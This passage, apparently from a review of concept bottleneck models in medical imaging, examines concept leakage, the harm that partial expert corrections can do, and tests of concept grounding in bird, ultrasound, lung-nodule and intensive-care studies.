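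The nearly equal concept AUCs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the shared labels for each species let a model predict the concepts just by recognising the species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these labels match what annotators recorded for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. They accept that leakage can be useful when concepts are incomplete, but argue that judging whether it is benign requires knowing where the extra information comes from and whether the concept scores still depend on visible evidence.

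The shared labels also make corrections look more useful than they would be in a clinic. The "true" value of a concept depends only on the species, so each correction gives the model a clue taken from the correct answer. In medicine, this would be like looking up the typical findings for the patient's real diagnosis and entering those instead of what the X-ray shows.

The top-five comparison has a different weakness because it ignores everything below fifth place. If five concepts each add 1 to a species' total and 500 unlabelled numbers each add 0.02, the unlabelled numbers supply 10 of the 15 points, but none makes the list. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of its input. If the encoder made an unlabelled number ten times larger and the head made its weight ten times smaller, every prediction would stay the same, but the number would drop down the ranking.

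Full-correction training also doesn't work for every design. In a jointly trained CBM with one soft score per concept, the hidden information is in the score itself, so correcting the score erases that information. When Espinosa Zarlenga trained such models on the nine animal concepts with the full-correction loss, they started out more accurate than the independent CBM but lost accuracy as he corrected concepts, the same problem as in the biopsy example.

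CEMs avoid this problem because their vectors still contain the extra information after a correction, but they are vulnerable to the alignment leakage that Parisini and colleagues described. A CEM can therefore respond well to corrections without using its concepts as an expert would. Good results may also depend on familiar inputs. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), an earlier paper that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, found that leakage can prevent corrections from properly improving accuracy when the inputs differ from the training data.

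### When correcting a concept makes the answer worse

The reply by Verghese and colleagues brings together people from both sides of the debate. Its authors include Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, who helped to develop the CTL and ICL leakage scores. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

harm(S) = (average loss after correcting S) − (average loss before any correction)

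A positive value means entering true information made the model's predictions worse on average. The harm is full if S contains every named concept and partial if it contains only some.

They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation is exact and sufficiency holds almost perfectly. Their proof uses a small artificial model, which works as follows with one choice of numbers:

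1. The concept C and a missing factor U are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. The answer is Y = C + 10U, so it is 0, 1, 10 or 11.
3. The encoder predicts C wrongly in 1% of cases.
4. The side channel doesn't contain U itself. It contains 0 if U equals the predicted concept and 1 if they differ.
5. The head works out U by combining the concept value with the side channel, and then computes the answer.

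Before any correction, the head always gets U right, because the side channel used the same predicted concept that the head receives. Its only errors come from C. They have a size of 1 and occur in 1% of cases, so the mean squared error is 0.01.

Now suppose that C and U are both 0 but the encoder has predicted C = 1:

| | Concept value | Side channel | U as worked out by the head | Prediction | True answer | Squared error |
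|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

The user has entered the right value, but the side channel still encodes "U differs from the concept", which was true only of the wrong value. The head therefore gets U wrong, and its answer is off by 10. This happens whenever the user corrects a mistake, so the mean squared error rises from 0.01 to 1.00.

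Localisation is exact in this model because both sides of the formula equal 1 bit. Sufficiency nearly holds because the side channel provides 0.92 of the 1 bit that the true concept leaves out. In general, if the encoder is wrong with probability p and the missing factor adds b to the answer, correction raises the error from p to b²p. Reducing p brings the model closer to perfect sufficiency, and increasing b can make the harm arbitrarily large.

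If a model's side channel contained U, correction would be safe and the error would fall from 0.01 to 0. This safe model misses localisation by 0.08 bits, the harmful model misses sufficiency by the same amount, and each meets the other condition exactly. So the two conditions give no clear reason to prefer the safe model.

Even perfect scores on both conditions don't guarantee that correcting a concept will reduce error. Suppose the side channel contains U and a flag that is 1 whenever the encoder gets the concept wrong. The head can learn to flip the concept value when the flag is 1, so its answers are always right. If a user then corrects the concept, the head flips the correct value back to the wrong one. Both conditions hold exactly, but the correction raises the mean squared error from 0 to 0.01.

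These examples show that the two conditions can't certify that a model is safe to correct, but they don't undermine the full-correction loss in the same way. In the example from Verghese and colleagues, that loss would be 1.00 for the harmful model and 0 for the one whose side channel contains U, so training would strongly favour the safe model. However, the example has only one concept, so any correction is a full correction. When there are more concepts, the full-correction loss leaves most of the possible corrections unchecked.

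### Correcting some concepts but not others

A radiologist is unlikely to verify every concept for every patient. With 50 yes-or-no concepts, there are more than 10¹⁵ sets she could correct, and the full-correction loss measures only the case where she corrects all 50. The other sets matter because a partial correction can create a new error, as when only one of the two tumour volumes in TRACE is corrected.

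Verghese and colleagues tested partial correction on the bird photographs, using labels for each photograph rather than for each species. They created 80 sets of 50 concepts and trained hybrid CBMs on each set. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, and measured the average loss on the test photographs after each step.

As intended, the full-correction loss reduced the average harm after all 50 corrections, from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so correcting everything now helped slightly. But in 91.2% of the sampled correction orders, the model was still worse at some point along the way than before any correction.

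They therefore added a monotonic penalty, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

penalty = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

Suppose the loss for one photograph rises from 0.30 to 0.34 after the first correction, then falls to 0.28 after the second and final correction. The full-correction loss counts only the final 0.28. The monotonic penalty adds 0.04 for the increase at the first step. There are far too many possible steps to check them all, so training uses a small sample at a time. The penalty can change the head and the side channel but not the concept predictions. Otherwise, the model could reduce the penalty by predicting concepts less accurately.

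With both terms, the share of orders with a harmful point fell from 91.2% to 51.4%. Species accuracy hardly changed, at 78.1% with the penalty and 78.2% without it.

The 91.2% shows that partial harm is common, but not that it is serious. Verghese and colleagues counted any rise in average loss above 0.00000001 as harm. The worst harm at any point in the sampled orders averaged only 0.0054 nats across concept sets. A rise of that size means that the probability given to the correct species falls by about half a per cent of its value, for example from 0.700 to 0.696. The penalty reduced the average worst harm to 0.0004 nats. These figures are averages over all the test photographs, so they could hide a few cases in which a correction did much more damage, and those are the cases that matter for a patient.

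Lower harm can also come with worse predictions. In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) reproduced the reduction in harm on the birds, but the models trained with the penalty had a higher loss in all 80 concept sets. Almost all of the extra loss was present before any correction.

Incomplete concept sets made corrections riskier. On the bird data, sets that left more of the answer unexplained had more full harm, a higher worst partial harm and more correction orders with a harmful point. On artificial data, where Verghese and colleagues could check every possible order, incompleteness was linked to more full harm and more harmful orders, but not to a higher worst partial harm. This complicates the case for leakage, because Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage necessary precisely when concept sets are incomplete.

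Verghese and colleagues suggest that harm arises when a corrected concept no longer fits the rest of the representation, as with the outdated side channel in the earlier example. Marcou and colleagues address this with a model that learns how the concept scores and the side channel's unlabelled numbers vary together, and uses this to update those numbers whenever a user corrects a concept. On the 22-concept bird task, its accuracy rose from 68.2% before correction to above 90% with every concept corrected.

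When the side channel was large, the update alone was not enough to make corrections useful. With 500 unlabelled numbers and no full-correction loss, accuracy barely changed as Marcou and colleagues corrected more concepts. It rose strongly when they added the loss. They report average accuracy for each share of corrected concepts, so their results don't show whether correcting concepts in some orders still does harm partway through.

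The evidence so far partly supports both sides. Leakage does not always stop a model from responding well to corrections. But good results after every concept is corrected don't show that a model is safe when a user corrects only two or three, as clinicians probably would.

### Does the explanation cover what the model used?

A model could be accurate and respond well to every correction while its explanation left out most of what decided the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions when the concept set is incomplete. Given two models with partial explanations, he sees no reason to choose the less accurate one.

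This reply confuses explaining a patient's disease with explaining the model's output. An incomplete set of concepts can't fully explain why a patient has a disease, but a hard CBM's concepts fully determine its output, including its mistakes. A doctor who sees that the model used only tumour grade knows that it didn't use metastasis and can allow for that. With a leaky model, she doesn't know what information it used.

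Interpretability has been defined in testable ways, so the complaint that nobody has done this is also too strong. Debot and Marra say a model has functional interpretability if people can follow the calculation that leads to the answer, as with a linear head, and representation interpretability if the answer depends only on quantities that have a human meaning. A linear head that computes the answer from a single unlabelled number has only functional interpretability. Almudévar and colleagues require that a concept's score contain no further information about the input once the concept is known.

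The top-five comparison uses only the weights of a linear head, so it mostly concerns functional interpretability. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score, which compares a model's answers with and without its side channel, would test the other kind of interpretability directly. Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't report this score, but his accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. If the hybrid without its side channel were no more accurate than the independent CBM, its accuracy would fall by at least 25.7 percentage points, so its answer would have to change for at least a quarter of the photographs. For those birds, the 22 concepts on the screen would not account for the species the model predicted.

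A separate side channel still has a practical advantage over leakage inside the concept scores. In the biopsy example, if the designer moved the information about metastasis from the tumour-grade score to a side channel, entering "not high grade" would no longer erase it, so the correction would be safer. The clinician would still see a low-grade tumour next to a recommendation for aggressive treatment. But the system could now rerun the model with the side channel switched off and warn her if the recommendation changed. She would then know that the listed findings don't explain the advice and could order a body scan to look for another reason.

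## What have tests on medical models found?

Most of the correction tests described so far used birds, animals or artificial pictures. Lai and colleagues ran theirs on breast ultrasound, where a radiologist might in practice correct a model before reading its diagnosis. They found that a model can do less harm under correction because it responds less to every correction, including the useful ones.

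### Harm and help in breast ultrasound

Radiologists describe breast lumps with a standard vocabulary called BI-RADS. Lai and colleagues used six fields based on it: shape, margin, orientation, echo pattern, posterior features (such as a shadow behind the lump) and calcifications. Their images came from a private hospital collection and two public datasets, BUSI647 and BUS-BRA. A radiologist and a sonographer annotated the images independently, without seeing the pathology results, and a senior reader settled their disagreements.

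The models were concept embedding models (CEMs) that classified each lump as benign or malignant. The researchers trained them in two ways. Mean-case training minimises the average loss on each training image across all permitted sets of corrections, and worst-case training minimises the largest loss. The researchers trained 336 models, using both methods with seven combinations of image sources, four splits of the data and six random starting points.

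The definition of correction harm from Verghese and colleagues is a net figure, the rise in average loss. Lai and colleagues split it in two:

harm = average of max(0, loss after correction − loss before)

useful gain = average of max(0, loss before correction − loss after)

The loss after correction is then the loss before it, plus harm, minus useful gain. An invented example with four patients shows why both parts matter:

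| Change in loss after correction | Responsive model | Barely responsive model |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| Patient 2 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Patient 3 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| Patient 4 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| Harm | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Useful gain | 0.15 | 0.015 |

The second model does a tenth as much harm as the first, but it also uses only a tenth of the radiologist's help. A model that ignored the radiologist completely would have a harm score of zero.

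A bad starting prediction can also make net harm look low. Suppose correction raises one model's loss from 0.40 to 0.42, while another model's loss stays at 0.50. The second model has less net harm, although its loss is higher both before and after correction.

To remove this second effect, Lai and colleagues gave both models the same starting point. They took the uncorrected prediction of the mean-case model and added to it the change that each model makes in response to a correction. They then tried all 62 ways of correcting some but not all of the six fields. In each of 21 comparisons (seven training combinations, each tested on three sources), worst-case training lowered harm but lost more useful gain, so the loss after correction was higher. These are the results for models trained and tested on the same source, in nats:

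| Source | Harm removed | Useful gain lost | Rise in loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private collection | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| BUSI647 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.039 | 0.073 | 0.034 |

A rise of 0.034 nats means the probability given to the correct diagnosis falls by about 3% of its value, for example from 0.700 to 0.677. This difference is modest but can change decisions. In a further, exploratory test, the researchers corrected two fields per case and chose between the two training methods by harm or by loss. On every source, choosing by harm fixed fewer wrong diagnoses than choosing by loss, with a gap of 0.7% to 3.4% of all cases.

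The 21 comparisons are not fully independent, because they share images and models. On the private collection, some of the six random starting points gave the opposite result. The only test on reserved patients, which used 146 cases from BUS-BRA, went in the same direction as the overall result, but its margin of error included zero.

The shared starting point also means that these figures compare how the models respond to correction, rather than the models as a hospital would install them. Before any correction, the worst-case models ranked malignant above benign cases slightly better on all three sources. In one follow-up analysis, the result reversed when both models started from the worst-case model's prediction instead. The study therefore doesn't show that worst-case training is bad, but it does show that a hospital can't use a harm score to tell which of two models makes better use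 of its radiologists.

### Weak concepts behind a fair diagnosis

The ultrasound models were bad at recognising their own concepts. On BUS-BRA, they were right about a lump's orientation in 76% of cases, while always guessing the most common value would have been right in 79%. For the margin, the figures were 27% and 60%. Yet the models separated malignant from benign lumps with an AUC of about 0.71, and those for BUSI647 reached about 0.87 while recognising concepts only a little better. A user who took the six findings as the reasons for the diagnosis would be relying mostly on guesses.

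The experts' annotations were much more informative. The true margin alone predicted malignancy on BUS-BRA with an AUC of 0.80, better than the whole uncorrected model. Corrections could therefore help a lot, and a model that responds weakly to them wastes good information. When Lai and colleagues grouped cases by how many concepts the mean-case model got right, worst-case training reduced performance most in the group with the fewest correct concepts. The reduction was indistinguishable from zero where the model got nearly 90% of the fields right. Better concept encoders might therefore change the result.

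### What the monotonic penalty does

The monotonic penalty from Verghese and colleagues, which penalizes any single correction that makes a prediction worse, lowered harm on the bird data but raised the loss. To isolate its effect on the response to corrections, Lai and colleagues froze the concept predictions and the uncorrected answers, then retrained only the part of the model that produces that response. With the penalty, the first correction did 8.5% as much harm as without it but brought only 9.3% as much useful gain, so the penalty had mostly weakened the response overall.

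A much cruder method worked as well as the penalty or better. The researchers took models trained without the penalty and multiplied their response to every correction by a single number, typically about 0.13. These models matched the penalised ones on worst partial harm and had lower loss before, during and after correction. All these differences were small, around 0.005 nats after the researchers calibrated the models' confidence.

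The way the penalty counts harm may explain the lost gain. Suppose a correction lowers the loss by 0.10 for nine birds and raises it by 0.05 for a tenth. The average loss falls by 0.085, so the correction helps overall, but the penalty still counts the increase for the tenth bird. Training can reduce the penalty by making the correction matter less for all ten. In the penalised models, 83% of the remaining penalty on the training images came from steps at which the average loss fell. Lai and colleagues call this a candidate mechanism because they didn't test it directly. A penalty at 3% of the published strength achieved 28% of the harm reduction without raising the loss after partial corrections.

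### An exact guarantee for lung nodules

Lung nodules are small growths that show up on CT scans and are sometimes cancerous. *Certified, Not Explained*, which supplied the analysis of the Oracle Impurity Score, uses a CBM for nodules to study a guarantee about the image instead of the concepts. The model works as follows:

1. It cuts a small CT picture of the nodule into 64 patches.
2. A gate scores each patch and closes about two thirds of them.
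3. The network predicts six concepts from the open patches, such as spiculation (spiky edges) and texture.
4. A logistic regression turns the six concept probabilities into a probability of malignancy.

The guarantee is that, for a given set of closed patches, nothing in those patches can affect the concepts or the answer. The researchers proved this and then tested it. They held the set of closed patches fixed, filled those patches with extreme noise or air, and recorded the largest change in the output. That change was exactly zero in all 15 trained models.

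They also switched off parts of the gate to see which ones the guarantee depends on. The network has a "step size" for each patch, which controls how strongly the patch updates the network's memory, and researchers often treat it as a map of what the model used. Blocking the step size was neither necessary nor sufficient for the guarantee. Closed patches had to be blocked earlier, before an operation that mixes neighbouring patches. Without that earlier block, the unnormalised outputs (logits) changed by up to 5.4, even though the step size was still blocked.

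The guarantee holds only while the set of closed patches stays fixed. In normal use, the gate selects that set based on the whole image, including the patches it then closes. In a test on an earlier version of the model, the researchers replaced the closed patches with air and ran the gate again. Every one of those patches reopened, and the concept logits changed by 0.445 on average. The content of a closed patch can therefore still affect the diagnosis by changing which patches the gate closes.

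Even with the gate fixed, the open patches don't explain the diagnosis. The researchers retrained the model after shuffling the concept and malignancy labels among the training nodules. The new model was no better than chance at recognising malignancy, with an AUC of 0.48. But its gate maps had a correlation of 0.993 with those of the properly trained model, about the same as the 0.992 between two properly trained models with different random starts. The separate maps for each concept were no more sensitive to the labels.

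This happened because the researchers also trained the model on outlines of the nodules for half of the patients and did not shuffle those outlines, so the gate still learned where the nodule is. The location is useful to know, but a model that cannot recognise cancer produces the same map, so the map can't show why a nodule looked malignant.

Asking doctors whether a map looks right would miss this problem. In *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026), two radiologists examined heat maps from an ultrasound model and agreed that the highlighted regions matched the named concepts. Their agreement is evidence of plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The radiologists might well have approved a gate map from the model with shuffled labels too, since it also highlights the nodule.

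The same ultrasound paper tests faithfulness by setting high concept scores to zero, and finds that accuracy falls as more scores are zeroed. The head therefore depends on the scores, but the test can't establish what they contain, because removing a leaky score would also lower accuracy.

### When the expert's values make things worse

The lung-nodule model's concept predictions were also weak. Their average correlation with the radiologists' ratings was 0.40, compared with 0.51 for a CBM built on a standard image network. Replacing all six predictions with the radiologists' ratings usually helped, raising the average AUC from 0.84 to 0.89, but the improvement was steady in only 7 of the 15 models. In one of the five data splits, all three models did better with their own predictions than with the radiologists' ratings, and one model's AUC fell from 0.876 to 0.856 after the replacement.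 The researchers suggest that leakage or an unusual set of ratings could be responsible, but say they can't tell which.

Another possible cause is a mismatch between training and use. The model's final logistic regression was trained on predicted concepts. Tarek and colleagues warn that a task head trained this way can adapt to systematic errors in the predictions, so that replacing them with true values makes its answers worse. To counter this, they trained TRACE on a random mix of predicted and true measurements and penalised it when its answers with and without the true values disagreed.

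Another lung-nodule study, *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026), combines eight concepts with the nodule's size and reaches an AUC of 0.86, about the same as size alone, so the concepts may contribute little. The model's additive head lists what each concept contributed to a prediction, and a clinician can edit every entry. But if size alone predicts equally well, a detailed list of spiculation, margin and texture may make the diagnosis look as if it needed more reasoning than it did.

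### A leakage test in intensive care

*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (Narain, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) applied the CTL and ICL leakage scores to clinical records. Its model identifies acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, in the records of 1,953 intensive-care patients. The basic version predicts 14 concepts from measurements such as blood pressure and oxygen levels. Most are scores for how badly an organ is failing. The extended version adds eight concepts, such as pneumonia and cardiac failure, that a language model extracts from clinical notes.

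The extended model was 10 to 20% better on the reported measures. Narain and colleagues conclude that it leaks less, but the evidence for this is mixed. Averaged over the 14 concepts in their results, ICL (leakage between concepts) fell from 0.015 to 0.010, but CTL (leakage about the answer) rose from 0.012 to 0.020. They treat the difference in CTL as immaterial. If it is real, the rule from Parisini and colleagues doesn't rank the two models. Narain and colleagues also cite a near tripling of the mutual information between the predicted and true diagnoses, but that mainly measures accuracy, and leakage can raise it too.

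The bigger problem is that one of the eight concepts added to the 14 is the language model's overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS, which is the question the whole system is supposed to answer. The leakage scores don't cover this concept, because the added concepts have no true values to compare with. Narain and colleagues argue that the notes are independent of the labelling, but the clinician assigned the diagnoses by reading notes, radiology reports and heart scans, and the language model extracted its concepts from the same kinds of documents. In one case study, the language model wrongly reported ARDS and the system gave the same wrong answer. Changing that concept restored the correct answer, but this amounts to entering the diagnosis by hand.

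Their correction test has a different weakness. It covers only patients whom the model had misclassified, so any correction that changes the yes-or-no answer counts as a success, and corrections that spoil a right answer can't appear. They also tried replacing concepts with the average value from the training data, which says nothing about the individual patient. These are the results for the basic model when it changed three concepts independently:

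| Value entered | Missed cases fixed | False alarms fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's true value | 24 of 77 | 40 of 46 |
| The training average | 26 of 77 | 40 of 46 |

Average values worked as well as true values, so these successes aren't evidence that the model used the right information. The extended model's results on false alarms are better evidence, because true values fixed 45 of 55 and average values fixed only 10. A fairer test would also correct the values for patients the model had classified correctly and count how many answers became wrong.

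### Moving a model to another hospital

Clinicians would most want to correct a model at a new hospital, where the scanners, settings and patients may be different, but corrections may be least effective there. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* explains why. Correcting a concept in a CEM selects one of two vectors, but the network computes both from the image. If the image is unlike the training data, both vectors can contain values that the task head never encountered during training, so the head can receive unfamiliar values even when the user has entered the right finding. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

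An ordinary CBM has some protection because correcting a concept replaces its score with a constant, such as 0 or 1, so every correction removes some of the unfamiliar image's influence. Once all the concepts are corrected, the head receives the same input as it would for a clean image. In the experiments, the accuracy of ordinary CBMs on clean and noisy images converged as corrections accumulated, but CEMs remained much less accurate on the noisy images even with every concept corrected.

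Accuracy fell sharply even without severe noise. On birds, with a quarter of the usual concepts, a CEM classified about 74% of clean photographs correctly. With random specks on 5% of the pixels, it classified 24% correctly before any correction.

The researchers' remedy, MixCEM, divides each concept vector into a fixed part, which is the same for every image, and an image-specific part. It multiplies the image-specific part by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy in bits of the predicted concept probability. The model keeps 92% of that part at p = 0.99, 53% at 0.9 and nothing at 0.5. On noisy images, this made corrections far more effective than in a CEM. The safeguard depends on unusual images producing uncertain concept predictions, as the noisy bird images did. If a new scanner led to confident mistakes, the model would still keep most of the image-specific part. MixCEM also can't fully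 block the problem when the image is so poor that even an expert can't recognise the concept.

None of these experiments used medical data. The researchers mention a noisy but readable X-ray only as an example of where corrections should help. Clinical evidence on the same question is sparse:

- *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) states, as background to its own method, that corrections on medical images from outside the training domain often fail to improve performance consistently.
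- In the ultrasound study, the cost of worst-case training was larger whenever a model trained on one source was tested on another. For models from the private collection, the loss after correction rose by 0.009 nats at home and by 0.140 and 0.082 on the two public datasets. Several of the transferred models were poor at diagnosis to begin with.
- Narain and colleagues tried their models on 50 patients with a different ethnic mix and a lower share of ARDS. The extended model found 20 of the 21 ARDS cases, and the basic one found 12. The comparison concerns predictions, not corrections, and 21 cases are too few to establish that a model is robust.

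*Beyond Explanation* (2026) addresses differences between hospitals more directly. Its model for Mayo Clinic ultrasound scans separates irrelevant variables, such as the type of scanner and text on the image, so a user can turn down their influence. In its case studies, doing so corrected false predictions about ovarian masses. The method can only help with artefacts that somebody thought to name, and hidden information in the other concepts would remain.

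A hospital that adopts a concept model therefore can't rely on correction results from the site where developers built it, and would need to repeat the correction test on its own images. Repeating the test is most important for a CEM or a model with a side channel, because the clinician can't change some of what the head receives.

### How thin the evidence is

Few medical datasets have concept labels. *Measuring What Matters* counts which datasets appear in 123 papers on concept models since 2020. The table compares the birds with the five medical datasets among the ten most common:

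| Dataset | Task | Examples | Concepts | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Bird species | 11,788 | 312 | 72 |
| SkinCon | Type of skin lesion | 3,230 | 48 | 15 |
| Derm7pt | Melanoma | 2,022 | 7 | 10 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray findings | 224,316 | 14 | 7 |
| OAI | Knee osteoarthritis | 36,369 | 10 | 6 |
| PH2 | Melanoma | 200 | 7 | 4 |

The medical labels also have flaws. *Measuring What Matters* classifies the concepts in four of these five datasets as subjective, and CheXpert has no label for a finding that the original report didn't mention.

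Cost is the main reason for the shortage. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) describes annotation by radiologists as expensive, slow and hard to scale, and cites earlier work that extracts concepts from written reports instead. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) tried annotating only some patients, using mammograms and lung nodules. With concept labels for 10% of patients, its method recognised nodule concepts with an average AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.60 for a standard CBM and 0.50 for guessing. Its diagnoses were still close to those of a black box. As in the ultrasound study, good diagnoses can hide that a model has barely learned its concepts.

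The lung-nodule results overlap because all three studies described here take their concepts from the same public collection, LIDC-IDRI. In *Certified, Not Explained*, the "malignant" label is also an average of radiologists' ratings, not a biopsy result. The concepts and the answer therefore come from the same group of radiologists, and a correction may partly reveal their opinion of the nodule. That study used 764 nodules from 348 patients, looked at a single slice of each scan and had no external test. It also set aside 183 nodules for a final test, but these were consulted during development, and it reports no results from them.

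The correction tests were retrospective, with a computer entering values that experts had recorded earlier. None of the studies used the models to treat patients or measured whether patients did better. Lai and colleagues note that their test omits which findings a doctor would choose to check, how much she trusts the model and the burden of checking. The simulated corrections were also unusually reliable. Whenever the two ultrasound readers disagreed, the computer entered the value their senior colleague had chosen, whereas a clinician working alone would sometimes enter the other value.

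## Do concepts, prototypes and curves mean what they appear to mean?

A concept score can be accurate, contain no leaked information and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the patients with bone spurs in a set of knee X-rays are exactly the patients with a narrowed joint space. An encoder could measure only the joint space and output the result as "bone spur". Its score would match the radiologists' labels every time, so it would contain nothing beyond the true concept and its leakage would be zero. But if a new patient had a narrowed joint and no spurs, the encoder would still output "bone spur".

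Other self-explaining models can fail in a similar way. The picture used to illustrate a prototype may not show what the network matched. A curve of risk against blood pressure can depend on the fitting method as well as on the patient data.

### Does "wing colour" depend on the wing?

A concept is spatially grounded if its score depends on the part of the image that shows it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) uses the related term locality. It defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features that fully determines the concept, such as the tail pixels for "tail colour". A model respects locality if changes outside that region don't affect the concept's score. Locality differs from leakage, which concerns what information the score contains.

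The early heat maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, but heat-map methods can be unreliable, so Raman and colleagues instead blacked out one part of the image at a time and measured how much each concept score changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. A well-grounded score should change when its own part is hidden but not when an unrelated part is. They used the bird photographs and COCO, a set of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

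| Images | Model | Average change, own part hidden | Average change, unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes | Ordinary CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On the birds, removing an unrelated part changed the model's attribute predictions about as much as removing the relevant one, which is worrying. In one example, the model still predicted the tail colour after the tail had been removed, presumably from the head and body. A small change after removing the relevant part would not be worrying on its own, since most of the 112 attributes are absent from any given bird and removing a wing shouldn't turn "no blue wing" into "blue wing".

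Raman and colleagues see CEMs as a possible remedy because a richer representation of each concept should help the encoder tell concepts apart. The table gives little support for this, because the CEM's scores barely changed whichever part was removed.

Correlated concepts are an obvious cause. If tail colour nearly always goes with head colour, an encoder can learn either one and be right about both. Raman and colleagues prove that when a concept is correlated strongly enough with several others, an accurate predictor can exist that uses only those others. More varied training data helped. They measured the largest difference between a model's scores for two images in which the concept had the same true value. Training on half of the available concept combinations reduced this difference to 0.14 on the birds and the everyday scenes.

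Yet locality can fail even when there is no correlation to exploit. One experiment used artificial pictures of triangles and squares in which the shape at one position revealed nothing about the shape at another. Every network trained for the full 50 rounds predicted every concept correctly. The next step was to search for the change outside a concept's region that moved its score the most. The average shift was at least 0.4 in every model and above 0.9 in those with seven layers, and it depended mainly on depth rather than the number of parameters. These are worst cases, since such a search can produce images that no camera would take, but they show that perfect concept accuracy doesn't prevent an encoder from depending on irrelevant pixels. Neither stopping training early nor penalising large weights solved the problem without lowering accuracy.

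### A blue jay with a yellow crown

Hiding a part removes evidence without replacing it, so there is no new right answer to check. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) replaced one attribute with another. They used an image generator to make 38,400 pictures of familiar bird species with one wrong feature, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Ordinary prompts often failed to produce these birds, so they generated each one alongside a second bird that had the desired feature and kept the two pictures similar during the early steps. A vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) filtered the results, and people then checked samples.

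A grounded model should report the yellow crown and stop reporting the blue one. The first column of results gives agreement with the species-level labels on ordinary photographs:

| | Concept accuracy on ordinary photographs | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the removed attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.5% | 94.0% | 3.2% |
| Independent CBM | 96.7% | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Joint CBM | 96.9% | 34.3% | 46.0% |
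| CEM | 81.3% | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| Separate network for each concept | 79.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The two ordinary CBMs were more likely to report the attribute that had been removed than the one in the picture. In the blue jay example, the model output exactly the concept list of a normal blue jay. These CBMs also matched the species-level labels more often than people did on ordinary photographs. This can happen because a model can recognise the species and output the labels that all its training photographs share. Training on labels for individual photographs didn't fix this, since the independent CBM then found only 32.8% of the new attributes.

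Bader and colleagues stress that every CBM found the new attribute less often than the 50% expected from random guessing. That comparison is a little harsh, because a model that always predicts "absent" would find none of the new attributes but make no mistakes about the removed ones. The separate networks came close to always predicting "absent". The CEM predicted the new attribute far more often than the removed one, so it responded to the change, although it missed more than half of the new attributes. The pictures are also synthetic, and their unfamiliar look may have contributed to the models' errors, although it didn't confuse people.

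This kind of failure would be dangerous in medicine. If a patient has an unusual combination of findings, a model that reports the typical findings of the most similar disease would hide what makes the case unusual.

### What CBM-Bench measures

*CBM-Bench*, a set of tests for concept bottleneck models, combines the swapped-attribute pictures with measures of several other properties. It checks five properties of models trained on human concept labels:

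- **Spatial grounding.** Besides the swapped attributes, it uses the Energy Pointing Game (EPG). A heat-map method marks the pixels that raise a concept's score, and EPG is the share of this heat that falls inside the concept's annotated region. If 30 of 100 units of heat fall on the wing, EPG for "wing colour" is 0.30.
- **Semantic coherence.** A separate vision network describes the highlighted regions as lists of numbers, and the score is their average similarity across images that contain the concept. It is high if "beak" always highlights similar-looking things.
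- **Purity.** This measures whether each true concept matches one predicted concept much better than any other. If the best match scores 0.8 and the runner-up 0.3, purity is 0.5.
- **Output completeness.** This measures how quickly accuracy falls as the most useful concepts are removed.
- **Leakage.** The benchmark uses CTL, the score for extra information about the answer.

The researchers tested six models: an ordinary CBM, a CEM, the minimal CBM, the autoregressive CBM and two versions of a stochastic CBM, which represents how concepts vary together. They trained the models on the birds and on two sets of photographs with labelled object parts, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. The table gives the range across the six models, with EPG calculated from Grad-CAM, a widely used heat-map method.

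| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | EPG | Semantic coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 95–96% (minimal CBM: 72%) | 70–74% | 0.26–0.40 | 46–52% |
| PartImageNet | 98–99% | 9–75% | 0.11–0.17 | 42–45% |
| Pascal-Part | 96–97% (minimal CBM: 77%) | 52–83% | 0.06–0.07 | 34–40% |

So a model can predict 96% of bird concepts correctly while most of the heat for each concept lies outside the relevant part. *CBM-Bench* suggests that the models often use the whole object or a wide area around the part. That would explain why coherence is moderate while EPG is low, since a model that always uses the whole bird is at least consistent.

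EPG scores depend partly on the heat-map method. Switching to Guided Grad-CAM raises the ordinary CBM's score on the birds from 0.28 to 0.65 without any change to the model. The scores also depend on the size of the part. Heat spread evenly over the image would score 0.05 for a part that covers 5% of it, so readers can't judge whether 0.06 on Pascal-Part is better than chance without knowing how large the parts are.

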